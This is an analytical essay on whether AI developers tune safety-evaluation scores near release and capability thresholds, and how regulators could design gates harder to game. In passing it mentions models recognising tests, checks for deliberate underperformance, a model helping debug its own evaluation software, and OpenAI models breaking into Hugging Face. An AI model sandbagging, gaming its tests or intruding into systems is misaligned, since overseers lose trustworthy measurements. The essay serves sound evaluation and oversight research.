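xAI left out of Grok 4 Fast an instruction that would have lowered its scores, which is evidence against tuning, though weaker than it first seems. The instruction would have cut the score from 47% to 21% with reasoning, where the model passed anyway, and from 63% to 54% without reasoning, where it would still have failed. A developer that cared only about passing would therefore have had no reason to use it. The omission is better evidence that xAI wasn't trying to build a safety margin, since 47% was close enough to the threshold for a small change in the test to matter. xAI also published the instruction's effect, which a company hiding its control over the score would be unlikely to do.

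The two releases above the threshold are stronger evidence against gaming. xAI published failing scores of 63% and 71.9% and released the models anyway, rather than retesting until they passed. But xAI may have treated the rule as binding only for its main chat models, and not for a coding model or a fast mode. In that case it might still have tuned the main models, all of which passed.

**A loose threshold.** The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called the 50% threshold "comically bad", and it is hard to defend as a standard of honesty, since a model could lie on 499 of 1,000 questions and pass. But looseness alone doesn't explain the results. Most models would pass a loose enough threshold without gaming, yet two of the six scores for xAI's own 2025 models were above this one, and another was within sampling error of it.

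With so few scores, the pattern could be a **coincidence**. If Grok models of that period had true dishonesty rates between 40% and 49% when they reasoned, that would be enough to explain the results. Grok 4.1 without reasoning would also fit, at 46%. The coding model and the non-reasoning mode of Grok 4 Fast differed in ways that could plausibly raise the rate.

The explanation that fits best is that the threshold didn't constrain releases, because this accounts for the failures as well as the passes. If a failing model can go on sale the same week with one sentence of justification or none, then β, the value of passing, is close to zero and moving the score isn't worth the effort. In that case, the passing scores reflect how honest the models happened to be under prompts that xAI had chosen for other reasons.

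The same blog post argued that xAI violated its framework by releasing Grok Code Fast 1 and didn't directly acknowledge the violation. Its more basic objection was that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger that a capable model works against human control, even though xAI had made the MASK threshold its only numerical limit for loss-of-control risks. On this view, a regulator would learn little about the risk the threshold was supposed to cover, even from a perfectly honest test result.

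xAI did not answer these criticisms directly, at least at first. When the author republished the post in a newsletter, also as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI had not replied. The framework contains a partial defence. In it, xAI described realistic tests of deception as hard to build, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It also argued that it could watch for dishonesty in Grok's public conversations on the social network X and respond quickly. That could help with ordinary falsehoods that users notice. It is less useful against a model that lies well, or one that works inside private software.

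### A different test and no threshold

xAI kept the 50% limit for the rest of 2025. In its framework of 30 December, xAI (2025) repeated the MASK criterion and the clause on expected benefits, although it had already released two versions that exceeded the limit. It neither raised the threshold to cover them nor changed the clause to explain them.

The test changed first. The table omits Grok 4.3, for which Microsoft's *Grok 4.3* mentions a separate model card.

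| Model | Date of card | Version of MASK | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | "modified" | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026, corrected 17 August | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) does not explain the modification. xAI set the new score of 27% beside Grok 4's 43% and concluded that the new model was significantly more honest. But 43% is also the figure from August 2025, so xAI may have compared scores from two different tests. It suggested that better instruction-following might have caused the improvement. That would make sense if the prompt told the model to be honest, but a more obedient model should also be easier to pressure into lying. In another test in the same card, Grok 4.20 violated xAI's rules in 32% of cases when the system prompt encouraged misuse, compared with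 16% for Grok 4.

Grok 4.20 could also run as several cooperating agents, but xAI published no honesty score for that mode. xAI said that MASK has to override the system prompt, which interferes with the agents' instructions. This is a reasonable technical problem, but the December framework still required a dishonesty rate below 50%.

xAI dropped the threshold in the framework that took effect on 30 June. The new framework doesn't mention MASK or set any numerical limit, so the 1-in-20 gate is gone too (xAI, 2026). The company still promises to release a model only if its risks are acceptable, with a margin of security, but the decision rests on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The framework refers to risk tiers but doesn't give the boundaries between them.

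xAI doesn't seem to have removed the limit to rescue a failing model. Its latest published score was 27%, well inside the limit even if the modification had made the test somewhat easier. The timing is still awkward, because Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, eight days after the new framework took effect. xAI, by then trading as SpaceXAI, dated SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) six days after the launch. In that card, SpaceXAI calls the honesty score "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

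For Grok 4.5 the company used MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. The change is reasonable, because a model that voices a villain in a story hasn't deceived anyone, and the original grading may have treated some such answers as lies. But MASK creates pressure partly by giving the model instructions about how to behave, and a model that follows instructions to act as a dishonest sales assistant is also playing a role. A grader that excuses too much role-play would excuse the lying that the test is meant to measure.

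Grok 4.5's rate was about one-fortieth of Grok 4.20's, but the cards don't show how much of the drop came from a more honest model and how much from different grading rules. SpaceXAI could have separated the two effects by grading one model's answers under both sets of rules, but neither card reports this comparison. An outside rerun of the original test, with the prompts that customers get, would also help.

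SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a rate almost three times that of Grok 4.5. If the test still has 1,000 questions, this is a rise from about 7 lies to 19, or 2.4 standard errors. The rise wouldn't have mattered under the old rule, since both scores are far below 50%. The company corrected the Grok 4.6 result five days after the card's original date, and the changelog doesn't give the earlier figure.

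In the same card, xAI says that Grok 4.6 is below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological knowledge. The model scored 67.4% on the virology test for which xAI once suggested a limit of 15%, and on which expert virologists averaged 22.1%. The claim could be true under unpublished limits, but the June framework gives no numbers, so nobody outside the company can check how close the model came to them.

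## Scores near capability and compute triggers

xAI's threshold was a standard gate. At a capability trigger, the developer gains from a low score instead. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, contain many scores of this kind, and several landed very close to a threshold. Some laws also use the amount of computation spent on training as a trigger, and developers can control that much more precisely than a test score.

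### Anthropic's thresholds and the results near them

In 2025 Anthropic matched dangerous capabilities to AI Safety Levels (ASL). A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons required ASL-3 safeguards. The next thresholds covered substantial help to state weapons programmes and the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

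Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 distinguishes rule-out tests, where a low score is evidence that the model lacks a capability, from rule-in tests, which have a higher bar and where a high score is evidence that the model has it. Most of the tests were rule-out tests, and a score past the threshold led to closer scrutiny instead of automatic safeguards, so the thresholds were largely advisory.

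The table gives some of the closest results. "Pass" means the side that lets the developer proceed without that scrutiny.

| Test | Level of concern | Model | Result | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning to acquire a bioweapon, improvement from using the model | above 2.8× | Claude Opus 4 | 2.53× | pass |
| Writing a protocol to rebuild a virus, improvement from using the model | above 2× | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97× | pass |
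| Hard software tasks | above 50% of 45 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 (46.7%) | pass |
| Hard software tasks | above 50% of 45 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.24 (47.2%) | pass |
| AI research tasks | 0.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.604 | trigger |
| AI research tasks | 0.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.612 | trigger |
| Long virology task | above 0.80 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | pass |
| Long virology task | above 0.80 | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.81 | trigger |

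The results fall on both sides of the thresholds. A company that wanted to stay below its thresholds could easily have turned 0.604 into 0.599 with a slightly worse prompt. But crossing that threshold had little consequence for Anthropic, because it then judged the model on other grounds. A caliper test would be pointless here, since the table shows only selected results, the tests use different scales, and the models are close relatives from one company.

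Comparisons between companies are hard too. As of July 2025, Anthropic was the only one of seven developers to have reported a trial measuring how much its model helps people with a dangerous task, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025).

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers dangerous, to give itself time to prepare. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but not the dangerous level. An alert leads to closer testing and work on safeguards. A developer therefore gains less by staying below an alert threshold than by staying below one that blocks a release, so the payoff model predicts less bunching below alert thresholds.

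### What "just below" means on a small test

The hard software tasks are the 45 problems in SWE-bench Verified that should take an engineer more than an hour. Anthropic's threshold was an average above 50%, or 22.5 problems, over ten runs. Opus 4.5 solved 21, which Anthropic described as "just below" the threshold.

Averaging ten runs removes much of the luck in the model's attempts, but not the luck in which problems the test contains. For a real model scoring 50% on 45 problems, the standard error is somewhere between two extremes. If the model always solves some problems and never solves the others, ten runs carry no more information than one, and the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 45), or 7.5 percentage points. If it has a 50% chance of solving each problem, the standard error falls to 2.4 points.

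In the first case, Opus 4.5 was only 0.45 standard errors below the threshold. A model that could solve exactly half of all such problems would score 21 or lower on about 38% of tests this size. The score would have to be 16 or lower to show at the 5% level that a model's true rate is below half. Even Opus 4, which averaged 16.6 out of 42 on an earlier version of the set, wasn't clearly below the threshold by this standard.

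Opus 4.6 did barely better than Opus 4.5 on these problems, although it was more capable in many other ways. The stall probably reflects the benchmark or the models, though an auditor might suspect that Anthropic made less effort on a test where it wanted a low score. The two models also scored almost the same on the full set of 500 problems (80.9% and 80.8%), and Anthropic had every reason to raise that score because it advertises it. Contamination, which affected SWE-bench Verified, would have raised the score on these problems too, against Anthropic's interest.

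The weapons trials were smaller still. For Opus 4, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only the internet, and another group also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each "± 13%". The uplift is the ratio of these averages, about 2.5. If the control group had averaged 22.5%, the uplift would have been 2.8, the top of the range that Anthropic considered acceptable.

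The card doesn't define the "± 13%". If it is the standard deviation among nine people in each group, the standard error is 4.3 points for each average and about 0.47 for the uplift. A model with a true uplift of 2.8 would then score 2.53 or lower in more than a quarter of trials.

In the Opus 4.5 trial, experts with doctorates wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic had registered two warning signs in advance: an uplift above 2×, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18 in the group that used the model. The uplift was 1.97×, and the group averaged 5.8 critical failures. A control score about half a percentage point lower would have put the uplift above 2×.

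Both groups in this trial had four days, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial. More time raises the control group's score, which lowers the maximum possible uplift ratio. The control group's score works out at about 34%, so even perfect protocols from the other group would have given an uplift of only 2.9×. Anthropic disclosed the change and compared each model with its own control group, and there is no sign that it chose four days to lower the ratio. But a developer could lengthen a trial for that purpose, so a threshold stated as a ratio should come with a fixed trial length.

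Grading also adds uncertainty. Anthropic reported an average score of 0.668 for the Opus 4.5 group in that model's card but 0.61 in the next one, without explaining the difference. That difference is several times larger than the distance between 1.97× and the threshold.

Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 (2026) also made the condition for raising the alarm stricter, from fewer than 4.5 critical failures to fewer than 1.8. The change made no difference for Opus 4.6, whose group averaged 6.6. According to Anthropic, the group using the next model in the series, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 4.3, which would have raised the alarm under the old condition but not the new one.

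The order of events favours Anthropic. It warned in the Opus 4.5 card that it might update the threshold, because a single critical failure would probably ruin the protocol, and it made the change one model before the change mattered. Even so, anyone who saw only the Mythos Preview result would see a comfortable margin and not know that Anthropic had changed the threshold.

### Low scores and elicitation

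A low score doesn't rule out a capability, because the model might do better with a different set-up. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to make a piece of machine-learning code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a 200-fold speed-up would take a human expert about 8 hours and a 300-fold speed-up about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold, just short of the 8-hour mark, with the company's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and guides its attempts), but 427-fold, well past the 40-hour mark, with an experimental one. A developer that reported only the first result would have greatly understated what the model could do.

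Anthropic published both numbers and concluded that the available tools were limiting the model's performance. It has disclosed other weaknesses of this kind in its testing. Opus 4 scored 0.355 on the set of AI research tasks, below the older Claude Sonnet 3.7's 0.440. Anthropic suggested that this was partly because it had tuned the prompts mainly for the older model. Later it found a bug that had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could handle. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6, and the results didn't change its decisions.

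A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. On a set of unusual biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but taking its best answer out of 30 for each question gave 0.81. Anthropic preferred the average, reasoning that an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. For hacking challenges, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, Anthropic counts a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds. Both choices are sensible, but they make the trigger depend heavily on a judgement about the attacker.

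Some of Anthropic's practices raise scores that it has an interest in keeping low. For its automated biology tests, it runs several versions of a model, including ones without safety training, and reports the highest score. This is best-of-*k* selection that makes a model more likely to reach a trigger. But Anthropic uses an average for the software tasks, and it runs the weapons trials on only one early version because the trials take too long to repeat.

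Outside testers don't necessarily get closer to a model's limit. When one group tested Mythos Preview's ability to do AI research, the model rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished project. Anthropic noted that the testers were severely short of time, so the result was a lower bound.

Critics have questioned both the tests and how Anthropic runs them. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether tests like those used for Opus 4 measure an amateur's chances of making a weapon. Anthropic had already partly conceded this point in the card, calling written plans a much weaker proxy for the real task, which also requires materials, persistence and practical skill.

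The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.6* objected that Anthropic increasingly used Claude to evaluate Claude, with little human supervision. Anthropic had acknowledged this risk. Under time pressure, its staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, which in principle gave the model some influence over its own scores. Anthropic considered the danger small because it had found no evidence of coherent harmful goals in the model. This reasoning is a little circular, since that finding came partly from tests the model had helped to run.

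A developer can give outsiders more reason to trust a low score. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR, which wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, and the review suggested that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. The checklist still relies on the developer's word, but a specific false answer would be easier to expose later than a vague claim of thorough testing.

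### Safeguards applied without a clear result

Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× was on the pass side of the threshold, so Anthropic could have declared the model safe to release with ordinary safeguards. But the company judged the result too close to the threshold to rule out the danger, and released the model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic explained in *Activating ASL-3 protections* that its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed, and that it might relax the protections if later tests cleared the model.

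An auditor who only counted scores would put Opus 4 among the suspicious near misses, although its developer did the reverse of gaming by accepting the consequences of crossing the threshold. To interpret scores that bunch near a capability trigger, the auditor also needs to know what the developer did after each result.

The precaution was also fairly easy to take, because Anthropic had prepared the safeguards and wanted to practise using them before they became necessary. The value of passing, β, was therefore small. We learn less from this case about what a company would do if it had to delay a release to build safeguards it didn't have.

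The Opus 4.5 card is a partial comparison. Anthropic wrote that the evidence that the model was below the next biological threshold was "less clear" than it would like, but it didn't apply ASL-4 safeguards. A sceptic could say that the company is cautious only when it gives up little by it. In Anthropic's defence, the evidence was different. The protocols still contained several critical failures on average, and the threshold was much higher because it concerned help to a state weapons programme.

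Anthropic made its threshold for AI research matter less. Crossing it would have required ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written case that the model wouldn't cause serious harm by pursuing goals of its own. In the Opus 4.5 card, the company promised to write such a case for every later model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This removes the incentive for gaming without any need to detect it, because a developer that accepts the consequences in advance gains nothing from a low score. However, the protection depends on the quality of the written case, which Anthropic both writes and judges.

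### From scores to staff judgement

Anthropic's tests of AI research ability stopped being useful within about a year. Opus 4 scored below most of the thresholds, but Opus 4.5 crossed most of them, and Anthropic stopped treating the tests as sufficient to rule out dangerous capability. For Mythos Preview, the company reported the scores only for comparison and didn't use them in its decision.

A survey of Anthropic's own technical staff became more important. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, though the wording changed between models.

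| Model | Staff surveyed | Said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2 at first, 0 after follow-up |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 1, with no follow-up |

These samples are even smaller than the set of software tasks. Even if the staff had been chosen at random, zero out of four would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with about half of the company holding the opposite view, and zero out of 18 with about 15%. Anthropic didn't choose them at random. For Opus 4.5, it recruited mainly from its 30 heaviest users of Claude for coding, while for Opus 4.6 it deliberately included a wider range of staff.

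The follow-up for Opus 4.6 resembles the asymmetric checking in New York's schools. Besides the two people who thought the model could already replace a researcher, three thought it probably could within three months, given better tools. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It had reason to ask, because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. But the card doesn't mention any follow-up with the 11 people whose answer favoured release, and some of them may have misunderstood the question too.

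Four more people gave Mythos Preview an even chance of qualifying within three months. Anthropic did not do the follow-up this time, but wrote that it expected those numbers would have fallen if it had.

Anthropic also set no numerical thresholds in advance for the Opus 4.6 survey. For Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, it had ruled out the danger only if fewer than half of the staff thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold.

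In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR criticised Anthropic for relying on the survey of 16 people. It cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions, and argued that AI could speed up research substantially before it could replace a researcher entirely. METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report in response.

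*Claude Opus 4.6* objected more generally that if a model passes every test for a capability, the developer should either presume that the model has it or admit that it needed better tests. The post accepted that barely passing might be a fair defence, as Anthropic had argued for Opus 4.5, but added that "thresholds exist for a reason". Anthropic argues that its tests use short, well-defined tasks, whereas a researcher has to manage vague projects for weeks. That difference is real, but the argument would be more persuasive if Anthropic had said explicitly, before the model passed, that passing wouldn't count for much. It had implied this to some extent, since a rule-out test is only meant to be informative when the model fails.

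For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a new threshold from its revised policy. A model crosses it if it can replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers, or if it roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. To measure the pace, Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index and divided the recent slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the company split the timeline. Most of that range is above 2, but Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold because it attributed the gains to human researchers rather than AI. It acknowledged that this was the evidence it was least able to make public.

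Staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, since research also needs computing power, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned what the fourfold figure meant. Taken literally, it would mean that the model was as valuable as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now, which Redwood would consider a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. If staff meant something weaker, the figure is a poor basis for any calculation of overall progress.

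Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the policy, made the final decision, which the company called a "qualitative judgment". Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment. No statistical test can detect bunching in a series of such decisions. Anthropic again judged its later model, Claude Mythos 5, to be below the threshold for designing new biological weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than before.

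In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's summary, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) credited Anthropic for disclosing alarming information that it could have withheld.

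### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The frontier AI laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and California's applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations therefore exceeds the European threshold but not the American ones.

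Each threshold is a notch, and developers can control their position precisely. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens uses 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations. Cutting the text to 16.5 trillion tokens reduces this to 9.9 × 10²⁴, just below the European threshold. The developer can plan this before training starts, with very little noise and probably very little loss of quality.

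Under the payoff model, scores near the threshold should therefore form a sharp spike just below it, with a gap above. An auditor would need few models to detect this. If there were five models in two equal bands on either side of the threshold, and all five were in the lower band, the one-sided *p*-value would be 1/32, or about 0.03. Detecting developers who rerun a noisy benchmark after failing took about 150 scores.

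The incentive applies mainly to mid-sized developers. A company training a leading model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would have to cut its compute by 98% to get below the European threshold, and no plausible reduction in paperwork would justify that. A developer just above the threshold can also try to rebut the European presumption by arguing that its model isn't especially risky.

Nobody appears to have published a density test of training compute at either threshold. Legal scholars have written about the loopholes, which mostly concern what counts towards the total. A developer might leave out the compute it used to generate artificial training data, or to train a larger model whose answers a smaller one then learned to copy. These omissions lower the reported figure without changing the model, so they would produce the same spike just below the threshold as shorter training runs would.

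The main obstacle to a test is that many developers don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it from a model's size, hardware or performance. Suppose a model used 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations and estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction. About 47% of the estimates would be above 10²⁵. Errors of this size would spread a sharp spike just below the threshold into a broad hump across it, and a density test would not detect the spike.

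Official records would be much better, but providers notify the Commission only about models above the threshold, so these notifications, like China's list of approved services, show only one side of the histogram. The EU's AI Office could assemble both sides, because the AI Act also requires most providers of smaller general-purpose models to document their training compute and give it the documents on request.

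Even with exact figures, a spike below 10²⁵ could have an innocent cause, because engineers may plan training budgets around round numbers. An auditor could check for similar spikes at amounts with no legal consequences, such as 3 × 10²⁵, and compare models planned before and after the law. Comparing developers that sell in Europe with those that don't would be better still, since only the first group has a reason to stay below the European threshold.

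## Evidence beyond the distribution, and gates that are harder to game

A regulator deciding about one model can learn more from a fresh test, a record of every run, and settings the developer fixed before seeing a result than from the distribution of scores. It can't wait for several hundred comparable scores, and even a clear spike in their distribution wouldn't show whether that model's score was inflated. The gate's designers can also make gaming less worthwhile.

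### The held-out retest

A held-out retest compares the reported score with an outside tester's score on fresh items. A drop is evidence of gaming if it is larger than sampling error and selection would explain.

Suppose a model needs at least 50% to pass, its developer reports 53%, and the model scores 48% on the fresh test. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of √(1.6² + 1.6²), or about 2.3 points. The 5-point drop is 2.2 standard errors, and a drop this large would occur only about 1.4% of the time if the developer had run the test once and reported the score honestly.

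If the developer ran ten equally good variants and reported the best, selection alone would cause an average drop of 2.5 points, and a drop of 5 points or more would happen about 9% of the time. The table gives the drop an auditor would need to see for each number of variants tried.

| Independent tries behind the reported score | Average drop from selection alone | Drop significant at the 5% level (one-sided) |
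|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.7 points |
| 5 | 1.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 2.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 27 | 3.2 points | 6.1 points |

So a 5-point drop is good evidence against a developer that claims to have run the test once, but if the developer admits to ten tries, the drop is weak evidence of anything worse than reporting the best one. Either way, the fresh score of 48% is the better estimate of the model's true score, because nobody selected it. A regulator that can get a fresh score should usually base the verdict on it and decide separately whether the developer gamed the test.

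The auditor can cause a drop too, by retesting only the models with impressive scores. If true scores vary around an average with a standard deviation of 5 points, a model that scores 10 points above the average will drop by 0.9 points on average when retested, because some of its lead was luck. Fresh items may also be harder than the old ones. The auditor can check this by giving both tests to older models whose developers couldn't have tuned them on either. If those models drop by 3 points as well, the fresh test is probably just harder.

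For one model, the retest detects only fairly serious gaming. With 1,000 items in each test, it has a 37% chance of detecting 3 points of inflation and an 80% chance of detecting about 5.6 points. A much larger fresh test would lower the inflation detectable with 80% probability to about 4 points but no further, because the error in the reported score would remain.

Fresh questions also don't help if the model recognises that it is taking a test. In Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says models are starting to do this. Alignment benchmarks, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, have a similar problem. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training improved the behaviour or only taught the model to game the benchmarks. The retest should therefore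 vary the format as well as the questions, and include tasks that look like ordinary use.

### A log of every run

The table above is useful only to an auditor who knows how many tries the developer had. A complete log would record the time, model version, settings, questions and score of every run, including those the developer abandoned.

A log can also show how the developer decides which tests to repeat. Suppose it contains 27 first runs, of which 12 failed and 15 passed, and the developer repeated 9 of the failures and 2 of the passes. If it had chosen those 11 runs without regard to the results, the chance of including at least 9 failures would be about 0.2%. Inferring the same habit from the distribution of published scores could take hundreds of models.

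The developer keeps the log, so its staff might try the test informally on another machine, or practise on a close copy, and record only the official attempt. An outside party can make this harder by holding the test questions and releasing them only after registering each run. It can also compare the log with the developer's computing records.

Someone then has to review all the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A log of scores should be easier to review than the material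 in that investigation, because counting runs is easier than judging what a model was trying to do.

### Settings fixed before the result

Before the official run, the developer can give the regulator or an evaluator a plan that specifies the model version, system prompt, tools, number of attempts, grader, sample size and conditions for a retest. The developer could still choose favourable settings, but without knowing which would produce a pass. xAI's honesty rule didn't specify the system prompt, so xAI could leave that choice until after the test.

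A developer that finds a broken grader should fix it, even if that means departing from the evaluation plan. It can report the scores from before and after the fix, and commit in advance to searching for bugs as hard when the model passes as when it fails.

Fixed settings have a bigger drawback at a capability trigger. Testers often learn how to get the best from a model only by working with it, and a plan that fixed a mediocre prompt in advance would produce a low score. For these triggers, it makes more sense to set a minimum effort, let testers go beyond it, and count the highest result.

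*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard under which developers would disclose what their chemical and biological evaluations test, how they conduct them and how the results inform decisions. These disclosures would help an outsider design a fair retest. But a report written after the test can't prove when the developer chose the settings, so it also needs a dated plan.

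### Gating on a confidence bound

A confidence-bound gate removes most of the luck at the threshold by requiring the whole of a confidence interval to be on the pass side. Take an honesty test with 1,000 items, where the dishonesty rate must be below 0.50. A one-sided 95% bound extends 1.645 standard errors of 0.0158 each, so the highest score that passes is

0.50 − 1.645 × 0.0158 ≈ 0.474

A model with a true rate of 0.50 now passes about 5% of the time instead of half the time.

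By using the confidence bound, the designer also gives developers a reason to pay for better tests. At an ordinary gate, a model one point short of the threshold has a 26% chance of passing a 1,000-item test and a 42% chance of passing a 100-item one, so a weak model benefits from a small, noisy test. Under the confidence bound, the margin shrinks as the number of items grows, and with 4,000 items a score of 0.487 is enough.

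The margin causes some acceptable models to fail. A model with a true rate of 0.474 fails half the time, and a developer that wants a 95% chance of passing must lower the true rate to about 0.448. For weapons trials with ten people in each group, the margin might be so wide that hardly any model could pass.

The main objection is that the bound accounts only for sampling error. A developer can train on the test questions to get the score down to 0.47 as easily as to 0.49. It can also rerun the test. With ten independent tries, a model with a true rate of 0.50 has a 40% chance of passing at least once. A regulator could correct for ten tries by lowering the limit to 0.459, but it would need a complete log to know how many tries the developer used.

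### Raising the standard when developers can falsify the test

In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study the best test a regulator can design when the party being tested can secretly falsify its result at a cost. They find that the regulator should require a higher standard than the one it cares about, and those that deserve to pass will falsify their way up to it. The regulator should also give some of those that don't deserve to pass a chance of approval, so that falsifying is no longer worth the cost for them.

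The payoff model shows why this odd arrangement can work. Suppose the regulator wants models whose true score is at least 90%, passing adds 10 to a developer's payoff, and each percentage point of falsification subtracts 2. Developers then have no reason to falsify by more than 5 points. If the regulator demands 95%, only models with a true score of at least 90% can reach it within that limit.

Now suppose passing is worth 30, enough to justify faking up to 15 points. The regulator would have to demand an impossible 105%. Even if it demanded a perfect score, developers could profitably fake one for any model above 85%. The developer of a model at 88% would spend 24 to gain 30, a profit of 6. But if the regulator approved one in five models that reported 88%, an honest report would also be worth 6 on average, and the developer would have no reason to falsify the score. If the chance of approval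 rose steadily from zero at 85% to a third just below 90%, the regulator would approve about a sixth of the undeserving models in that range instead of all of them.

I doubt that any safety regulator could defend approving dangerous models by lottery, and the regulator would need to know how much each developer gains and spends to do the calculation. Raising the standard is more practical, but it forces an honest developer whose model deserves to pass to either game the test or fail. Developers could instead meet the higher standard by improving their models, which would be good for safety, whereas falsification in the theory doesn't improve the models.

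Perez-Richet and Skreta also find that the regulator can do better if it has some way to detect falsification, because it can then discount suspicious results. This requires more grades than pass and fail. At a release gate, a held-out retest could help detect falsification, and a large unexplained drop in score could lead to provisional approval or a further test.

### Obligations that grow gradually

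A regulator can also turn the notch at the threshold into a kink by adding obligations gradually as the score gets worse. If the full set of obligations costs a developer 10 and moving a score costs 2 per point, spreading them evenly over more than 5 points makes gaming unprofitable.

Spreading obligations over a range of scores works badly against cheap methods. If a new prompt changes the score at a cost of 0.2 per point, the same obligations would have to be spread over more than 50 points. Some obligations are also hard to divide. A company can monitor more users or test for longer as a score rises, but it can't release a model's weights to the public by degrees.

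A gradual gate may also lead many developers to game a little, with no spike for an auditor to find. If all of them gain the same 2 points, the regulator can subtract 2 points from every score. Correcting the scores is harder when some developers are much better at gaming than others, because a high score may then reflect either a good model or skilled gaming.

Frankel and Kartik (2022) analyse this case in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. Their main result is that a decision-maker should commit in advance to relying on the data less than would seem best once the data arrive. People then have less reason to manipulate the data, so the data become more informative.

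Here is an example of their argument. A regulator sets a developer's obligations by estimating the model's quality from its score, and gives the score a weight between 0 and 1. Gaming grows in proportion to the weight. At a weight of 1, differences in gaming vary as much as true quality and are unrelated to it. The regulator's average squared error, as a share of the variance in quality, is then

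(1 − weight)² + weight⁴

The first part comes from ignoring real differences in quality and the second from gaming.

| How the regulator uses the score | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 1.00 |
| Takes it at face value | 1 | 1.00 |
| Adjusts the weight to the data until neither side wants to change | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The gain from commitment is modest here, and the commitment is hard to keep. Developers who expect a weight of 0.59 game their scores less than usual, so once the scores are submitted, the regulator would make fewer errors that year by using a weight of 0.74. If developers expect the regulator to switch, they will game more.

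A sharp threshold relies on the score to an extreme degree, since a single point can change the outcome. The result therefore supports obligations that increase gradually with the score, and using other evidence alongside the benchmark. It gives less support to the advisory gates that most Western developers use, because a company that weighs the evidence again for each release hasn't committed to anything.

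### Undisclosed questions and thresholds

A developer can't train on questions it has never seen, but if it hosts the model during the test, it can record the questions as they arrive. The evaluator therefore needs either new questions for each model or a secure copy of the model that it can run itself.

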